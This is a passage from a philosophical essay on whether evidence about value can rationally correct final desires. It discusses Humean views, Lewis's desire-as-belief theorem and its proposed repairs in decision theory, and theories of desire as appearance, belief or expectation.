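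Smith objects that this primitive notion of a reason explains nothing. He thinks we *can* explain what a reason for a belief is. Hume's explanation seems to have been that one fact is a reason to believe another only if the first entails the second. This is too strict, since dark clouds are a reason to expect rain without guaranteeing it, but Smith thinks a better theory is possible. For instance, a fact might be a reason to believe something if it could give a person knowledge of it, by ruling out all the alternatives that she can't properly ignore. If we can explain reasons for belief in some such way but not reasons for desire, then our concept of a reason is what Smith calls a "ragbag", covering two things with nothing in common, like the concept of being either a number or a dog. Since it doesn't seem to be a ragbag, he concludes that reasons for desires must somehow reduce to reasons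 for beliefs, or else there are none.

*The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics* points out that this argument assumes that reasons for belief and reasons for desire are fundamentally alike. Parfit makes the same assumption for the opposite purpose. He argues that if reasons were natural facts, we couldn't have reasons to believe anything, including that reasons are natural facts. So the assumption alone doesn't favour Smith. Smith also needs the claim that reasons for belief can be explained in other terms, and he admits in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics* that he isn't sure how the details should go. Parfit could accept that dark clouds make rain more probable but say that whether this counts in favour of *believing* that it will rain is a further question. If counting in favour can't be explained in other terms, then both kinds of reason are primitive, and so still alike.

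Darwall instead denies that the two kinds of reason are alike, because he distinguishes formal aims from substantive ones. The formal aim of chess is to win, and its substantive aim is to checkmate the other king, which is what winning consists in. According to Darwall, belief has a substantive aim, truth, whereas desire has only the formal aim of being for what is desirable. So once you have established that it is raining, you don't have to ask whether you should believe it, but after the man has learned everything about how his brother came to respect him, he can still ask whether such respect is desirable.

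A Humean may see this as a reason to keep the words "by itself" in his thesis, since the evidence about the brother counts against the desire only together with a view about what is desirable. But the need for such a view doesn't show that views of this kind merely express what people already want. *The Similarity Hypothesis in Metaethics* makes a related criticism of Darwall, that even if we have to reason about what to do in order to *find out* what is desirable, it doesn't follow that our reasoning *makes* it desirable. Someone who thinks that the badness of agony doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning can accept Darwall's distinction.

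So Smith's charge against Parfit is not conclusive. But Parfit answers Hume only by rejecting Hume's assumption about reasons. That may be enough for people who are sure that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony, but nothing in Parfit's account of reasons will persuade a Humean who isn't sure of it.

Smith prefers to defend the Inheritance Thesis using an idea from the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. In *Normativity* (2008), she observed that many mental states have conditions under which they are correct. A belief is correct if it is true, trust is correct if the trusted person is trustworthy, and admiration is correct if its object is admirable. Feeling dizzy has no such condition. Thomson held that a reason for a mental state is whatever supports the proposition that the state is correct. If a desire is correct only when its object is desirable, then evidence that the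 object isn't desirable is a reason against the desire.

This directly challenges Hume's premise that evidence bears on a state of mind only through what the state represents as being so. Smith agrees with Hume that a final desire doesn't contain a belief that its object is desirable, but he thinks evidence about desirability still bears on it. He has to explain why. We can explain why evidence of trustworthiness bears on trust by saying that trusting someone partly consists in believing that she is trustworthy, but no such explanation is available for final desires. Smith instead argues that what is desirable for a person is what that person would want if fully informed and rational, so a desire that doesn't match what the person would then want is ill-informed or irrational.

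Even this does not refute the Humean thesis about final desires. If, as Hume's account suggests, a fully rational person only has to know the facts and be good at getting what he wants, then becoming fully rational needn't change anyone's final desires. The man who tortures a baby for fun would want to do it even if he were ideally rational in this sense, and by Smith's definition it would be desirable for him. Smith accepts this, and says that the Inheritance Thesis is necessary but not sufficient for disputing Hume's view of final desires. To show that evidence could make the torturer's desire irrational, Smith also needs an account of rationality that limits what an ideally rational person could want.

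## What evidence changes in decision theory

Decision theory gives the most exact account of an ideally rational person, and in its usual form it puts very few limits on what she could want. Decision theorists use two sets of numbers to describe a person. Her credences are her degrees of belief, from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Her utilities measure how much she wants various outcomes. To find the expected utility of an action, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by her credence that the action will lead to it, and adds up the results. A rational person does whatever has the highest expected utility.

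### A drug trial

Suppose a woman in pain is deciding whether to take a drug. Relief has a utility of 10 for her, and the drug's price and side effects have a combined disutility of 4. If her credence that the drug works is 0.8, the expected utility of taking it is 0.8 × 10 − 4 = 4. Doing nothing has an expected utility of 0, so she should take the drug.

She then reads about a trial in which the drug did badly. Conditionalisation, the standard rule for changing credences, requires her new credence in a proposition to equal her old credence in it given what she has learned. Suppose she thought that a result this bad had a 9% chance if the drug works and an 84% chance if it doesn't. Her credence that the drug works *and* the trial goes badly was 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.072, and her credence that it doesn't work and the trial goes badly was 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.168. So her new credence that it works is 0.072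 / (0.072 + 0.168) = 0.3. The expected utility of taking the drug is now 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so she should not take it.

Relief is still worth 10 to her. The trial changed the value of the means by changing a credence, but it did not change the value of the end, as a Humean would expect.

The example illustrates the Humean thesis about final desires but doesn't support it, because the model already assumes the separation between credences and utilities. Conditionalisation is a rule for updating credences, and the theory has no corresponding rule for utilities. If the woman stopped caring about relief after reading the trial, a decision theorist would describe her with new utilities but couldn't use the theory to determine whether she had made a mistake.

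In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) describe standard decision theory as perfectly compatible with Hume's view. Someone who rejects that view can accept the whole theory and add that certain beliefs rationally require certain desires. The interesting question is whether anyone can add such a requirement without contradiction.

### Jeffrey's measure of desirability

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory that gives a value to every proposition, whether or not anyone can bring it about. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, set out his formula. Divide the possibilities into cases S₁, S₂ and so on, so that exactly one of them must obtain. The desirability of a proposition A is then:

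V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × V(A and S₂) + …

Here P(S₁ | A) is the person's credence in S₁ given A. So V(A) is the average value of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely each is if A is true. On the usual interpretation, V(A) measures how much the person would welcome the news that A is true.

The proposition that the woman takes the drug can be true in two ways. If the drug works, the outcome is worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her, and if it doesn't, the outcome is worth −4. Before the trial, the weighted average is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × (−4) = 4, the same value calculated earlier.

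But we can also apply the formula to relief. Suppose relief followed by a good night's sleep is worth 12 to her, relief followed by a bad night is worth 7, and her credence that she would sleep well if she got relief is 0.6. Then relief is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 7 = 10. If she learns that her neighbours are having a party and her credence in a good night falls to 0.2, the value of relief falls to 8. So the 10 in the drug example was an average, and it stayed constant only because she learned nothing from the trial about what relief would be like.

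On Jeffrey's measure, evidence can change the desirability of any proposition except one so specific that it leaves no question open. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, note that on the standard picture a person's desire for such a proposition doesn't depend on her beliefs.

This concedes less to Hume's critics than it may seem to. A Humean can say that the party affected only the woman's instrumental desire for relief as a means to sleep. But the formula doesn't separate that desire from her final desire for relief, and people don't ordinarily desire completely specified possibilities. The Humean thesis is about desires for things like freedom from pain, and no number in Jeffrey's theory represents such a desire on its own.

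### Desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis used Jeffrey's theory to attack one of Hume's opponents. In *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999), Lewis imagines that your department is choosing between two job candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but a slightly better philosopher. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe this would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desires.

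Lewis answers that some desires are warm and others cold. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, because you feel enthusiasm at the thought. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but cold desires can move people too.

An opponent might accept this and say that your cold desire is simply what comes with believing that it would be good to hire Meane. Lewis turned this idea into an equation. For any proposition A, let A\* be the proposition that A is good. If we choose a scale on which values run from 0 to 1, a rational person's desire for A always equals her credence in A\*:

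V(A) = P(A\*)

This would matter a great deal to whether evidence can correct desires, because evidence against A\* would require a rational person to want A less, just as it requires her to be less confident of A\*. The equation does not threaten the Humean theory of motivation. As Bradley and Stefánsson point out, it concerns only rational people, and Smith himself wrote that a Humean can allow that rationality requires certain beliefs and desires to occur together.

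### Lewis's proof

Lewis argued that the equation leads to contradiction except in trivial cases. His original proof was algebraic, and in 1996 he published a simpler one. There he assumed that the equation continues to hold whenever the person learns something, that she learns by conditionalisation, and that learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A. Philosophers call this last assumption Invariance.

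Suppose she learns A. Her credence in A\* becomes P(A\* | A), so by the equation her desire for A becomes P(A\* | A) too. By Invariance, her desire for A is the same as it was before, when it equalled P(A\*). Therefore:

P(A\* | A) = P(A\*)

A and A\* must be probabilistically independent and remain so whatever the agent learns, but ordinary learning can easily make them dependent.

Let A be the proposition that Meane gets the job. Suppose your credence in A is 0.5, your credence in A\* is 0.4, and your credence that both are true is 0.2. Then P(A\* | A) is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, the same as P(A\*), so they are independent. A reliable colleague now tells you only that A or A\* is true. This rules out the case in which both are false, so you divide your credence in each remaining case by 0.7 to make the credences add up to 1 again.

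| Case | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A and A\* | 0.2 | about 0.29 |
| A but not A\* | 0.3 | about 0.43 |
| A\* but not A | 0.2 | about 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0 |

Your credence in A\* has risen from 0.4 to 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. But your credence in A\* *given A* is still 0.4, because the case you ruled out was entirely outside A. So A and A\* are no longer independent. According to the equation, your desire for Meane to get the job is now about 0.57. If you then learned that Meane had got it, your desire would have to fall to 0.4, which would violate Invariance.

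Weakening the equation to say that desires only roughly match beliefs about what is good doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit observe that updates like this one can make either side much larger than the other.

### Making the belief conditional

The number that didn't change in the example was P(A\* | A), which suggests an obvious repair. Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, replaced Lewis's equation with a conditional one:

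V(A) = P(A\* | A)

On this version, your desire for Meane to get the job is 0.4 both before and after your colleague speaks. The revision is sensible for other reasons too. If you trust the other voters' judgement, the news that they had chosen Meane would be evidence that the choice was good, and it seems reasonable to take that into account in deciding how welcome the news would be. Price now matches a person's desire for A to how confident she would be that A is good if she learned that A was true, rather than to a belief she already has.

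Lewis replied in 1996 that Price's equation turns out to be another theory in disguise, which he called Desire by Necessity. To see why, consider possibilities so specific that each settles everything, including what is good. Given such a possibility, the credence that it is good must be 1 or 0. Let G be the proposition that one of the good ones is actual. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of A is then just the credence that A would come true in one of the good ways:

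V(A) = P(G | A)

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, reconstructs why Lewis was dissatisfied with this. Lewis wanted to refute opponents who hold that a person's desires depend on her beliefs, but who allow that two rational people with the same evidence may want different things. Desire by Necessity rules out such differences if G is the same for everyone. Lewis did not try to refute it, and called it a form of anti-Humeanism but "not the right form".

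Desire by Necessity also gives evidence a small role. Since P(G | G) is always 1, a rational person wants G to the highest degree whatever she learns, and evidence affects only how likely she thinks other things are to involve G. She is like the woman with the drug, except that every rational person has the same end. A person who cared about something other than G would be irrational regardless of his evidence.

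Campbell answers that G can differ from person to person, as long as for each rational person there is some proposition that plays the role of G. This makes disagreement possible again, but a Humean could say almost the same thing. If a person sorts the fully specific possibilities into those she likes and those she doesn't, the proposition that one of the liked ones is actual will satisfy the equation. We could call this anti-Humean only if we knew that she likes those possibilities because she believes they are good.

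Campbell also argues that Lewis's proof begs the question. He claims that if the equation V(A) = P(A\*) is true, P(A\*) must equal the conditional credence that something good happens given A. A and A\* could not then vary as they do in the table, and independence would never fail. The problem with this objection is that the table treats A and A\* only as two propositions that might each be true or false. In earlier work on "if" sentences, Lewis had argued that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a conditional credence of this kind. Campbell replies that those results are controversial, and that appealing to them would be a different argument from the one he criticises. That is fair, but if A\* has to behave in a way that no proposition can, his objection does not help defenders of the equation.

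### Expected goodness

Lewis's equation has another defect, unrelated to updating. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that you are sailing with two good friends, Ann and Bob, who fall overboard and may drown. You are almost certain that it would be good if Ann were saved, with a credence of perhaps 0.95. You also think it would be about twice as desirable for both to be saved as for Ann alone, meaning that, if the worst outcome is that both drown, you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither. According to the equation, your credence that it would be good to save both should then be about 1.9, which is impossible. With six friends in the water, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one could be no higher than about one in six.

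The trouble is that being confident that something is good is not the same as thinking it very good. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, offered an equation that respects this difference, on which a rational person desires something to the extent of its *expected* goodness. If g stands for each degree of goodness the world might have, then:

V(A) = the sum, over every g, of g × P(the world is good to degree g | A)

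You may now be almost certain that saving Ann alone would be good to degree 10 and almost certain that saving both would be good to degree 20.

The formula also determines how evidence about value should change a desire. Suppose the man who wants his estranged brother's respect for its own sake is 90% confident that it is worth 10 and 10% confident that it is worth nothing. His desire should have a strength of 9. When he finds out that his brother admires only ruthless people, his confidence that the respect is worth 10 falls to 20%, and his desire should fall to 2. The arithmetic is the same as for the drug, but here the evidence changes his desire for an end.

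Broome held that his equation is compatible with the Humean thesis. Humeans and their opponents should both accept it, he held, because they differ over what ultimately makes one possibility better than another. Humeans say that people's desires do, and on that view the degrees of goodness may simply measure how much the man would like each possibility. He then learned from his discovery about his brother which possibility he was in, not how good it was.

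Bradley and Stefánsson show that sorting the possibilities in Jeffrey's formula by how good they are gives Broome's equation. Anyone who accepts Jeffrey's theory and thinks possibilities can be ranked in this way is therefore committed to the equation. Broome gives up the claim that for each A there is one proposition, A\*, such that a person's credence in A\* equals their desire for A. He warned against equating the probability that A is good to some degree with the *conditional* probability that the world is good to that degree given A, since Lewis's earlier results seem to rule this out.

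*A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* challenges even this weaker view. In it, Nissan-Rozen argues against both Desire by Necessity and Broome's equation by proving that the thesis and three other conditions, which he considers reasonable, can hold together only in trivial cases. A defender of expected goodness can reject one of the three conditions, so the proof doesn't settle the matter, as a contradiction within the equation itself would.

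### Letting the meaning of "good" shift

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but notice that it keeps A\* fixed while the person's credences change. They suggest that A\* may be indexical, so that which proposition it is depends on the person's state of mind, much as the proposition expressed by "I am tired" depends on who says it. If A\* can become a different proposition when you hear from your colleague, then the rise from 0.4 to 0.57 is a rise in your credence in the old A\*, and it needn't affect your desire.

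Lewis had foreseen this move and thought it "too easy". If we may choose a new A\* for each state of mind, we can nearly always find a proposition whose credence happens to equal the strength of the desire. That proposition need not have anything to do with goodness.

Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories in ethics give independent grounds for letting A\* shift. One is subjectivism, on which "hiring Meane would be good" means that the speaker approves of hiring Meane. This makes disagreement puzzling, since if you approve and I disapprove, we could both be telling the truth. They reply that people may assume their minds work alike, in which case a difference in attitudes is a sign that somebody has gone wrong and there is something to discuss.

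They have a better example in the consequentialist view that the right action is the one the agent should expect to do the most good, given her credences. On this view, what is right for her changes when her credences change, regardless of what she approves of. If you and I have read different trials and so disagree about whether she should take the drug, one of us can learn from the other.

The indexical view preserves the match between belief and desire, but its subjectivist version makes evidence less useful for correcting desires. If "good" means what I approve of, then evidence that something isn't good is evidence that I don't approve of it. I could discover that I was wrong about what my attitudes are, but not that the attitudes were mistaken. The consequentialist version leaves more room for correction, because the good that the agent tries to bring about need not depend on her attitudes.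 For the same reason, though, A\* shifts only when it is about which action is right.

### Whether Invariance is true

Bradley and Stefánsson reject the proof itself, because they think Invariance is inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory. He assigned a value of 0 to a tautology, a proposition that is bound to be true, since it could never be news. Applying his formula to the tautology that B is either true or false gives:

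0 = P(B) × V(B) + P(not-B) × V(not-B)

Suppose B is the proposition that you will survive the day. If your credence in B is 0.99 and surviving is 100 units better than dying, the formula gives surviving a value of 1 and dying a value of −99. If your credence rises to 0.999, those values fall to 0.1 and −99.9. If you are certain you will survive, surviving has a value of 0. Jeffrey concluded that nobody can desire what they already believe to be true, and Bradley and Stefánsson find a similar idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates says that people desire what they don't yet have. If so, learning A usually does change the value of A.

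But the difference of 100 between surviving and dying stays the same in this example; only the zero point moves. If we measured values from a fixed point instead, learning A would not change V(A), because the weights in Jeffrey's formula are already credences given A. So whether Invariance holds depends on the scale.

When you learn that Ann is safe, the value of her being saved falls to the neutral level on Jeffrey's scale. Lewis's original equation then implies, oddly, that your credence that her rescue was good must fall too. Bradley and Stefánsson recognise that people who believe in objective value may find this unacceptable. They reply that the order of possibilities from worse to better can stay fixed while the numbers representing it change. This is a good answer if "good to degree 10" describes a position relative to what you already expected. It is less convincing if A\* is the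 ordinary claim that Ann's rescue was good, since nobody becomes less sure of that on hearing that she is safe.

Their own proposal keeps Broome's equation and lets each degree of goodness cover different possibilities as the zero point moves. Like Hájek and Pettit, they give up the assumption that claims about goodness have fixed contents, but their reason is how Jeffrey's scale works, not what people mean by "good".

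In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997), Byrne and Hájek suggest another way out through causal decision theory, on which we evaluate an action by what it would bring about rather than by what it is evidence for. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that Invariance also fails in causal decision theory, but add that the simple causal version of the equation still can't handle the example of Ann and Bob.

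Lewis defended Invariance by arguing that learning A could change the value of A only by changing the value of some fully specific possibility in which A is true. But such a possibility already includes a complete account of what is good, so we can value it without consulting our own opinions on the matter. In Lewis's own example, he has to say that it would be good for everyone to be in terrible pain for ever if pain were the only good thing, even though he thinks pain is in fact no good.

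Bradley and List think this argument is ambiguous. A theory of what is good may settle how to value the facts, but it doesn't obviously settle how to value a world in which that theory is true. They compare this to scoring a decathlon. Once the scoring rules are fixed, an athlete's results determine how good he is. But an athlete who is bad at the 100 metres and good at the high jump may prefer rules that favour high-jumpers, and he would change his mind if he learned that he was going to do well in the 100 metres.

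Bradley and List also construct a model in which Invariance and a restricted version of Lewis's equation are both true. Each possible world has a factual part and an evaluative part, and a person's credence in a world is her credence in its factual part multiplied by her credence in its evaluative part. So if A is purely factual and A\* purely evaluative, they are independent and remain so whatever facts she learns. Lewis's counterexample doesn't arise, because "A or A\*" is partly about what is good, so learning it isn't learning something purely factual. Bradley and List think the equation is most defensible for complete descriptions of the facts, where no further fact could bear on whether things would be good, and they don't claim that credences about facts and values can always be separated in this way.

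This model is consistent, but it comes close to conceding Hume's position. Since A\* is independent of every purely factual proposition, nothing a person learns about the facts, whether from a drug trial or about her brother, can change her credence in A\*, and so nothing of that kind can change her desire for A. She can revise the desire only by learning something about value itself.

Bradley and List say that the defender of the equation should give up Invariance if factual and evaluative propositions are sometimes correlated. Such propositions are correlated, for example, when you trust the voters who chose Meane. Learning of their choice then gives you evidence that it was a good one, so it would not be strange to want more strongly for Meane to have the job.

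### The scope of the theorem

The theorem shows that there can't be a fixed proposition A\* for each A such that a rational person's credence in A\* equals her desire for A however she updates, if learning A never changes the value of A (Invariance) and she can learn propositions like "A or A\*". According to Bradley and Stefánsson, *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference*, a later attack on the equation, also relies on Invariance.

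The proof does not depend on what A\* means. Lewis read it as a claim about objective goodness, but Bradley and Stefánsson point out that it could equally be the claim that A would satisfy the person's desires. Subjectivists, who think that value depends on desire, would therefore face the same contradiction if they held that a rational person wants things exactly as much as she believes they would satisfy her desires. This makes it hard to use the theorem to argue that desires are not answerable to evidence about value.

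The theorem also leaves it possible that evidence about value should change how much someone wants a thing for its own sake. Under Broome's equation, it should if a person can be wrong about the degrees of goodness, as philosophers who treat desires as evaluations believe. If those degrees only reflect what she already wants, her credences about them can change even though none of her final desires was mistaken.

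## Theories on which desires answer to evidence about value

According to Broome's equation, someone who gets evidence that a thing is less good than she thought should want it less. But the equation doesn't explain why desires should respond to such evidence at all. If a desire is only a disposition to act, evidence that its object is worthless seems as irrelevant to it as to a habit of blushing.

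Some philosophers reply that a desire is more than a disposition. They have variously proposed that wanting something is having it appear good, believing that one has a reason to pursue it, or being in a state that includes an expectation about what it will be like. On each proposal, a person can be wrong to want something, though in different ways.

The philosopher Peter Railton gives a test case in Lauria and Deonna's collection *The Nature of Desire* (2017). A law graduate gets her dream job at a leading private firm in New York. She works hard, becomes a partner well ahead of schedule, and then says she has learned that this isn't the life she wants. If she wanted the partnership only as a means to a satisfying life, a Humean can easily explain what happened, because she falsely believed that it would lead to one. If she also wanted to be a partner for its own sake, the question is whether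 what she has learned can show that this desire was mistaken.

### Desires as appearances of the good

Dennis Stampe proposed in 1987 that desire is a kind of perception. On his view, if you want something to be the case, it seems to you that it would be good, just as what you perceive seems to you to be so. Sergio Tenenbaum and Graham Oddie have defended related views. Oddie holds that to desire something is for it to appear good in some way, and to be averse to it is for it to appear bad in some way.

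An appearance is distinct from a belief. A white rose looks pink through tinted glasses even to someone who knows it is white, and another drink can appear good to a man who knows it would be bad for him. Conversely, you can believe a reliable critic who says a film is good but feel no desire to see it. The theory can therefore easily explain why some desires, like illusions, persist after a person's judgement changes.

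On this theory, evidence bears on a desire in the same way that it bears on how things look. Being a partner appears good to the ambitious graduate. If it isn't good, her desire misrepresents it, and anything that reveals this is a reason not to trust the desire. Evidence about where a desire came from can also be a reason not to trust it. Oddie imagines that a demon gives a woman, whom he calls Radiowoman, a desire for nearby radios to be on. She feels drawn to the prospect, and is satisfied when she hears one come on. If she finds out about the demon, she will realise that her desire is no guide to whether it is good for radios to be on, just as someone who knows about the Müller-Lyer illusion has no reason to think the lines differ in length. The theory would also explain what is wrong with a desire that a hypnotist planted.

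Radiowoman is a variation on Quinn's man who turns on every radio he finds. If the demon had given her only his disposition, she would find herself turning radios on and might sincerely deny wanting to. Oddie follows Stampe in thinking that a bare disposition gives a person no reason to act, whereas a perception of something as good would. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker object that appealing to appearances doesn't make Radiowoman's behaviour easier to understand, because it is just as puzzling that radios should appear good to her. That seems right, but because radios appear good to her, she could still be wrong about them, which the man could not be if he had only the disposition.

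A mistaken desire is different from a harmful one. In another of Oddie's examples, a demon threatens to bring about the worst possible outcome unless you desire it. It would then be good for you to desire that outcome, but the outcome itself would still be bad. Oddie concludes that a desire fits its object when it represents the object accurately, whatever the benefits of having the desire. The lawyer's ambition may have kept her studying for years and still have misrepresented the life she wanted.

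The comparison with perception is a problem for anyone who wants to refute the Humean thesis that evidence cannot make a final desire *irrational*. Someone who knows that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal is not irrational just because the lines still look unequal. If desires are appearances of the same kind, a lawyer with conclusive evidence that partnership is worthless might be irrational to pursue it, but not to keep feeling its appeal. On this theory, evidence can show that a final desire is misleading, but the theory needs some addition to establish that evidence can make the desire irrational.

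Archer doubts that desires inform us about anything in the way perceptions do. When it looks as if it is raining, the appearance gives you a reason to believe it is raining by putting you in touch with the rain. If you seem to see a pink elephant, the experience gives you a reason to go to hospital, but not because of anything about elephants. Archer accepts that desires can provide reasons in this second way. Someone with a compulsive desire to wash his hands for a sixth time has a reason to wash them if it would bring him relief. But Archer argues that nobody has established that desires put us in touch with independent considerations, and that as guides to action they are rationally no better than coin-flips. If Archer is right, the lawyer's desire did not mislead her about partnership, just as a coin-flip would not have misled her.

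### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, defends the bolder theory that to desire to do something just is to believe that you have a normative reason to do it. On this view, if you want to read Asimov's *Foundation*, you believe you have a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. If you have lost your scarf and believe that this is a reason to buy another, you thereby want to buy one. The reason need not be moral or outweigh the reasons against. Gregory discusses only desires to act, and assumes that he can treat other desires as desires to bring something about.

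On this theory, evidence bears on desires because it bears on beliefs. The graduate wanted to become a partner because she believed that something about a partner's life gave her a reason to. Her years at the firm are evidence that nothing did. If she kept the desire despite overwhelming evidence of this kind, she would be irrational in the same way as someone who sees a dry street outside and still believes it is raining. So Gregory's theory, unlike the appearance theory, directly contradicts the Humean thesis.

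Gregory supports the theory by pointing out that people revise their desires in light of reasons. If he offers you his spare plane ticket to China and asks whether you want it, you will think about the sights, the food and the weather. If he persuades you that there are no good reasons to vote Conservative, you may rationally stop wanting to. But a Humean can explain these examples without accepting the theory. Perhaps you think about the food because you want to eat well, and about the weather because you want to be comfortable. The examples show that evidence corrects many desires, but not that any of those desires are final.

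Gregory argues that a desire can be a belief, even though this may seem impossible if beliefs must fit the world and the world must fit desires. He takes the metaphor of fit to describe two roles, being sensitive to evidence and having the power to motivate, and argues that one state can play both. As in Little's reply to Smith, the two roles concern different propositions. The graduate's state represents it as true that she has a reason to become a partner, and represents her becoming one as something to be made true. Calling the state a desire draws attention to its power to motivate, and calling it a belief draws attention to its sensitivity to evidence, which Gregory compares to having two names for a multi-purpose penknife. He postpones discussion of Lewis's theorem.

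### Hunger, weakness of will and addiction

Hunger seems to be a desire that is not a belief, since it simply comes over people and has a distinctive feel. Gregory answers that the word covers both a feeling, mostly in the abdomen, and a desire to eat, and that each can occur without the other. People want dessert when they are no longer hungry, and may want to eat out of politeness. Someone on a religious fast may feel hungry but have no desire to eat. The feeling is not a belief, but people usually believe it is a reason to eat, and Gregory identifies the desire with that belief. This distinction seems reasonable, although many people who fast would say that fasting is hard because they want very much to eat. Gregory could reply that they believe they have some reason to eat and a stronger reason not to.

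Sally, a smoker, knows she has very good reasons to quit, but she goes on smoking. Gregory thinks she wants to quit but isn't motivated enough. If you asked her whether she would prefer to stop, she would surely say yes, which is why her situation is so frustrating. He thinks desires have the power to motivate but don't always do so, just as beer has the power to inebriate but doesn't always make people drunk. He can therefore say that a depressed person may still want to do what she believes she has reason to do.

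Cravings are harder to explain. Amy has been addicted to heroin for years and believes she has very little reason to take it, but craves it intensely. Gregory describes her in several ways that are consistent with his theory. She may have a weak desire for heroin that motivates her much more than it should. She may be subject to a drive or compulsion that isn't a desire at all. Both may be true, and she may also have an ordinary desire to avoid withdrawal.

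Gregory responds similarly to an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who imagines eagerly reading advertisements for new computers while believing that he has no reason to buy one. Gregory suspects that Scanlon believes he has some reason, since Scanlon would presumably accept a free upgrade if it involved no trouble. The desire is probably also weak, even though it keeps coming to mind. Gregory, for example, wants to avoid torturing people much more than he wants bacon sandwiches, but he thinks about the sandwiches more often.

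Each of these descriptions is plausible, but together they weaken the connection between what people want and what moves them. If evidence corrects Amy's desires but leaves her craving as strong as before, a Humean can restate his thesis as a claim about cravings, drives and whatever else gets people to act. He may also suspect that Gregory calls a state a desire only when it responds to evidence. To answer this, Gregory needs grounds independent of his theory for distinguishing desires from drives.

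### Two film trailers

Gregory uses two film trailers to argue that desires follow beliefs rather than appearances. A trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* makes the film look thrilling, but he knows from reviews and friends that it is terrible. A trailer for *The King's Speech* makes that film look excruciatingly dull, but the same sources say it is excellent. He didn't much want to see the first film, but he made sacrifices to see the second. More generally, advice and reflection change people's desires but rarely change how things appear to them.

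A defender of the view that desires are appearances of value can say that *Conan* still had some appeal for him, as the theory predicts, and that he wanted to see *The King's Speech* only as a means to an enjoyable evening. She can also question whether appearances of value resist correction as strongly as the Müller-Lyer illusion does. A plate of mushrooms may stop looking appetising once you learn that they are poisonous. If how good something appears depends partly on your beliefs about it, evidence can change the appearance by changing those beliefs, and a desire based on an irrational belief may itself be open to criticism.

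Gregory replies that if information can change appearances of value so readily, it is unclear how they differ from beliefs. This is perhaps too hasty. The mushrooms may become unappetising without your forming any view about whether they are good, and some people's appetites take a while to change after they learn something new. But his reply does challenge the comparison with vision, because the more an appearance of value responds to reasons, the less it resembles the perceptions that were supposed to explain it.

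### Desires with expectations built in

Railton develops his theory from Hume's account of belief. Hume noticed that you have the same thing in mind whether you believe that it will rain or merely imagine it, and he concluded that belief must be a particular feeling or manner of conceiving something. Railton adds that this feeling tends to strengthen or weaken with the evidence, whereas you can go on imagining rain whatever the forecast. On his model, a person who has some confidence that it will rain expects rain, and her confidence rises or falls when experience meets or violates the expectation.

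He proposes that desire has the same structure:

1. The person favours something to some degree.
2. This leads her to expect it to be satisfying or beneficial, and motivates her to bring it about or sustain it.
3. Her favouring grows stronger or weaker depending on whether experience meets, exceeds or disappoints the expectation.

The graduate liked the idea of being a partner, so she expected it to be satisfying and worked for it. Being a partner was worse than she expected, and her desire weakened. Evidence changed her desire through the difference between the experience she expected and the one she had. She didn't first have to judge that partnership was bad, and for a long time she may not have known why she was unhappy.

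The claim that her desire weakened is ambiguous. Once she is a partner, she can hardly go on wanting to *become* one, even if she loves the job. Oddie distinguishes such forward-looking desires from preferences, which can remain when a person becomes certain about the facts. He imagines Héloise, who yearns for God to exist, then finds a proof that convinces her, and later decides that the proof is a sham. She is hopeful, satisfied and frustrated in turn, but she prefers throughout that God exist. A contented partner likewise still prefers being a partner to not being one. The disappointed lawyer has lost that preference, and this is the loss Railton has to explain as learning.

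Hume might reply that evidence cannot correct a preference, because a preference is neither true nor false. Railton answers that a degree of confidence isn't true or false either. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain has not said anything false if the day is dry, but her credence can still fit the evidence well or badly. This is a good objection to the idea that only what is true or false can answer to evidence. It doesn't entirely remove the difficulty, because the object of a credence is itself true or false, and a high credence is closer to the truth when its object is true. For desire, Railton needs something else that a degree of favouring can be close to or far from, and he says that it can be out of proportion to a thing's actual value.

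Railton therefore gives desire both directions of fit. The favouring can misrepresent how valuable something is, while the motivation is directed at making the world match the desire. He draws on Berridge's work on liking and wanting to show that these components are distinct. Dogs whose stomachs experimenters kept full through a feeding tube still wanted to eat when food was put in front of them, which counted against psychologists' earlier view that food was rewarding because it reduced hunger. Railton takes this to show that the dogs had a favourable representation of eating. The components separate in addiction, where people may crave a drug that no longer gives them any euphoria. So Railton can count Amy's craving as a desire, but one that has gone wrong because her liking no longer regulates her wanting.

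Pober (2024) defends a similar view in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*. On Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's earlier theory, to desire something is for the brain's reward system to treat it as a reward when it arrives. Pober instead identifies desire with the system's expectation that the thing will be rewarding. If the lawyer's reward system never treated partnership as a reward once she had it, the earlier theory seems to imply that she never wanted it. On Pober's theory, she did want it, but her expectation that it would be rewarding was wrong.

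### Whether she wanted something else all along

A Humean can object that the expectation reveals the real object of the desire. *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), which responds to an earlier paper by Railton, describes someone who wants to try an exotic fruit because he expects a novel and pleasant taste. His desire to try the fruit sounds purely instrumental, since he really wants the taste. Likewise, the lawyer may only ever have wanted a satisfying life.

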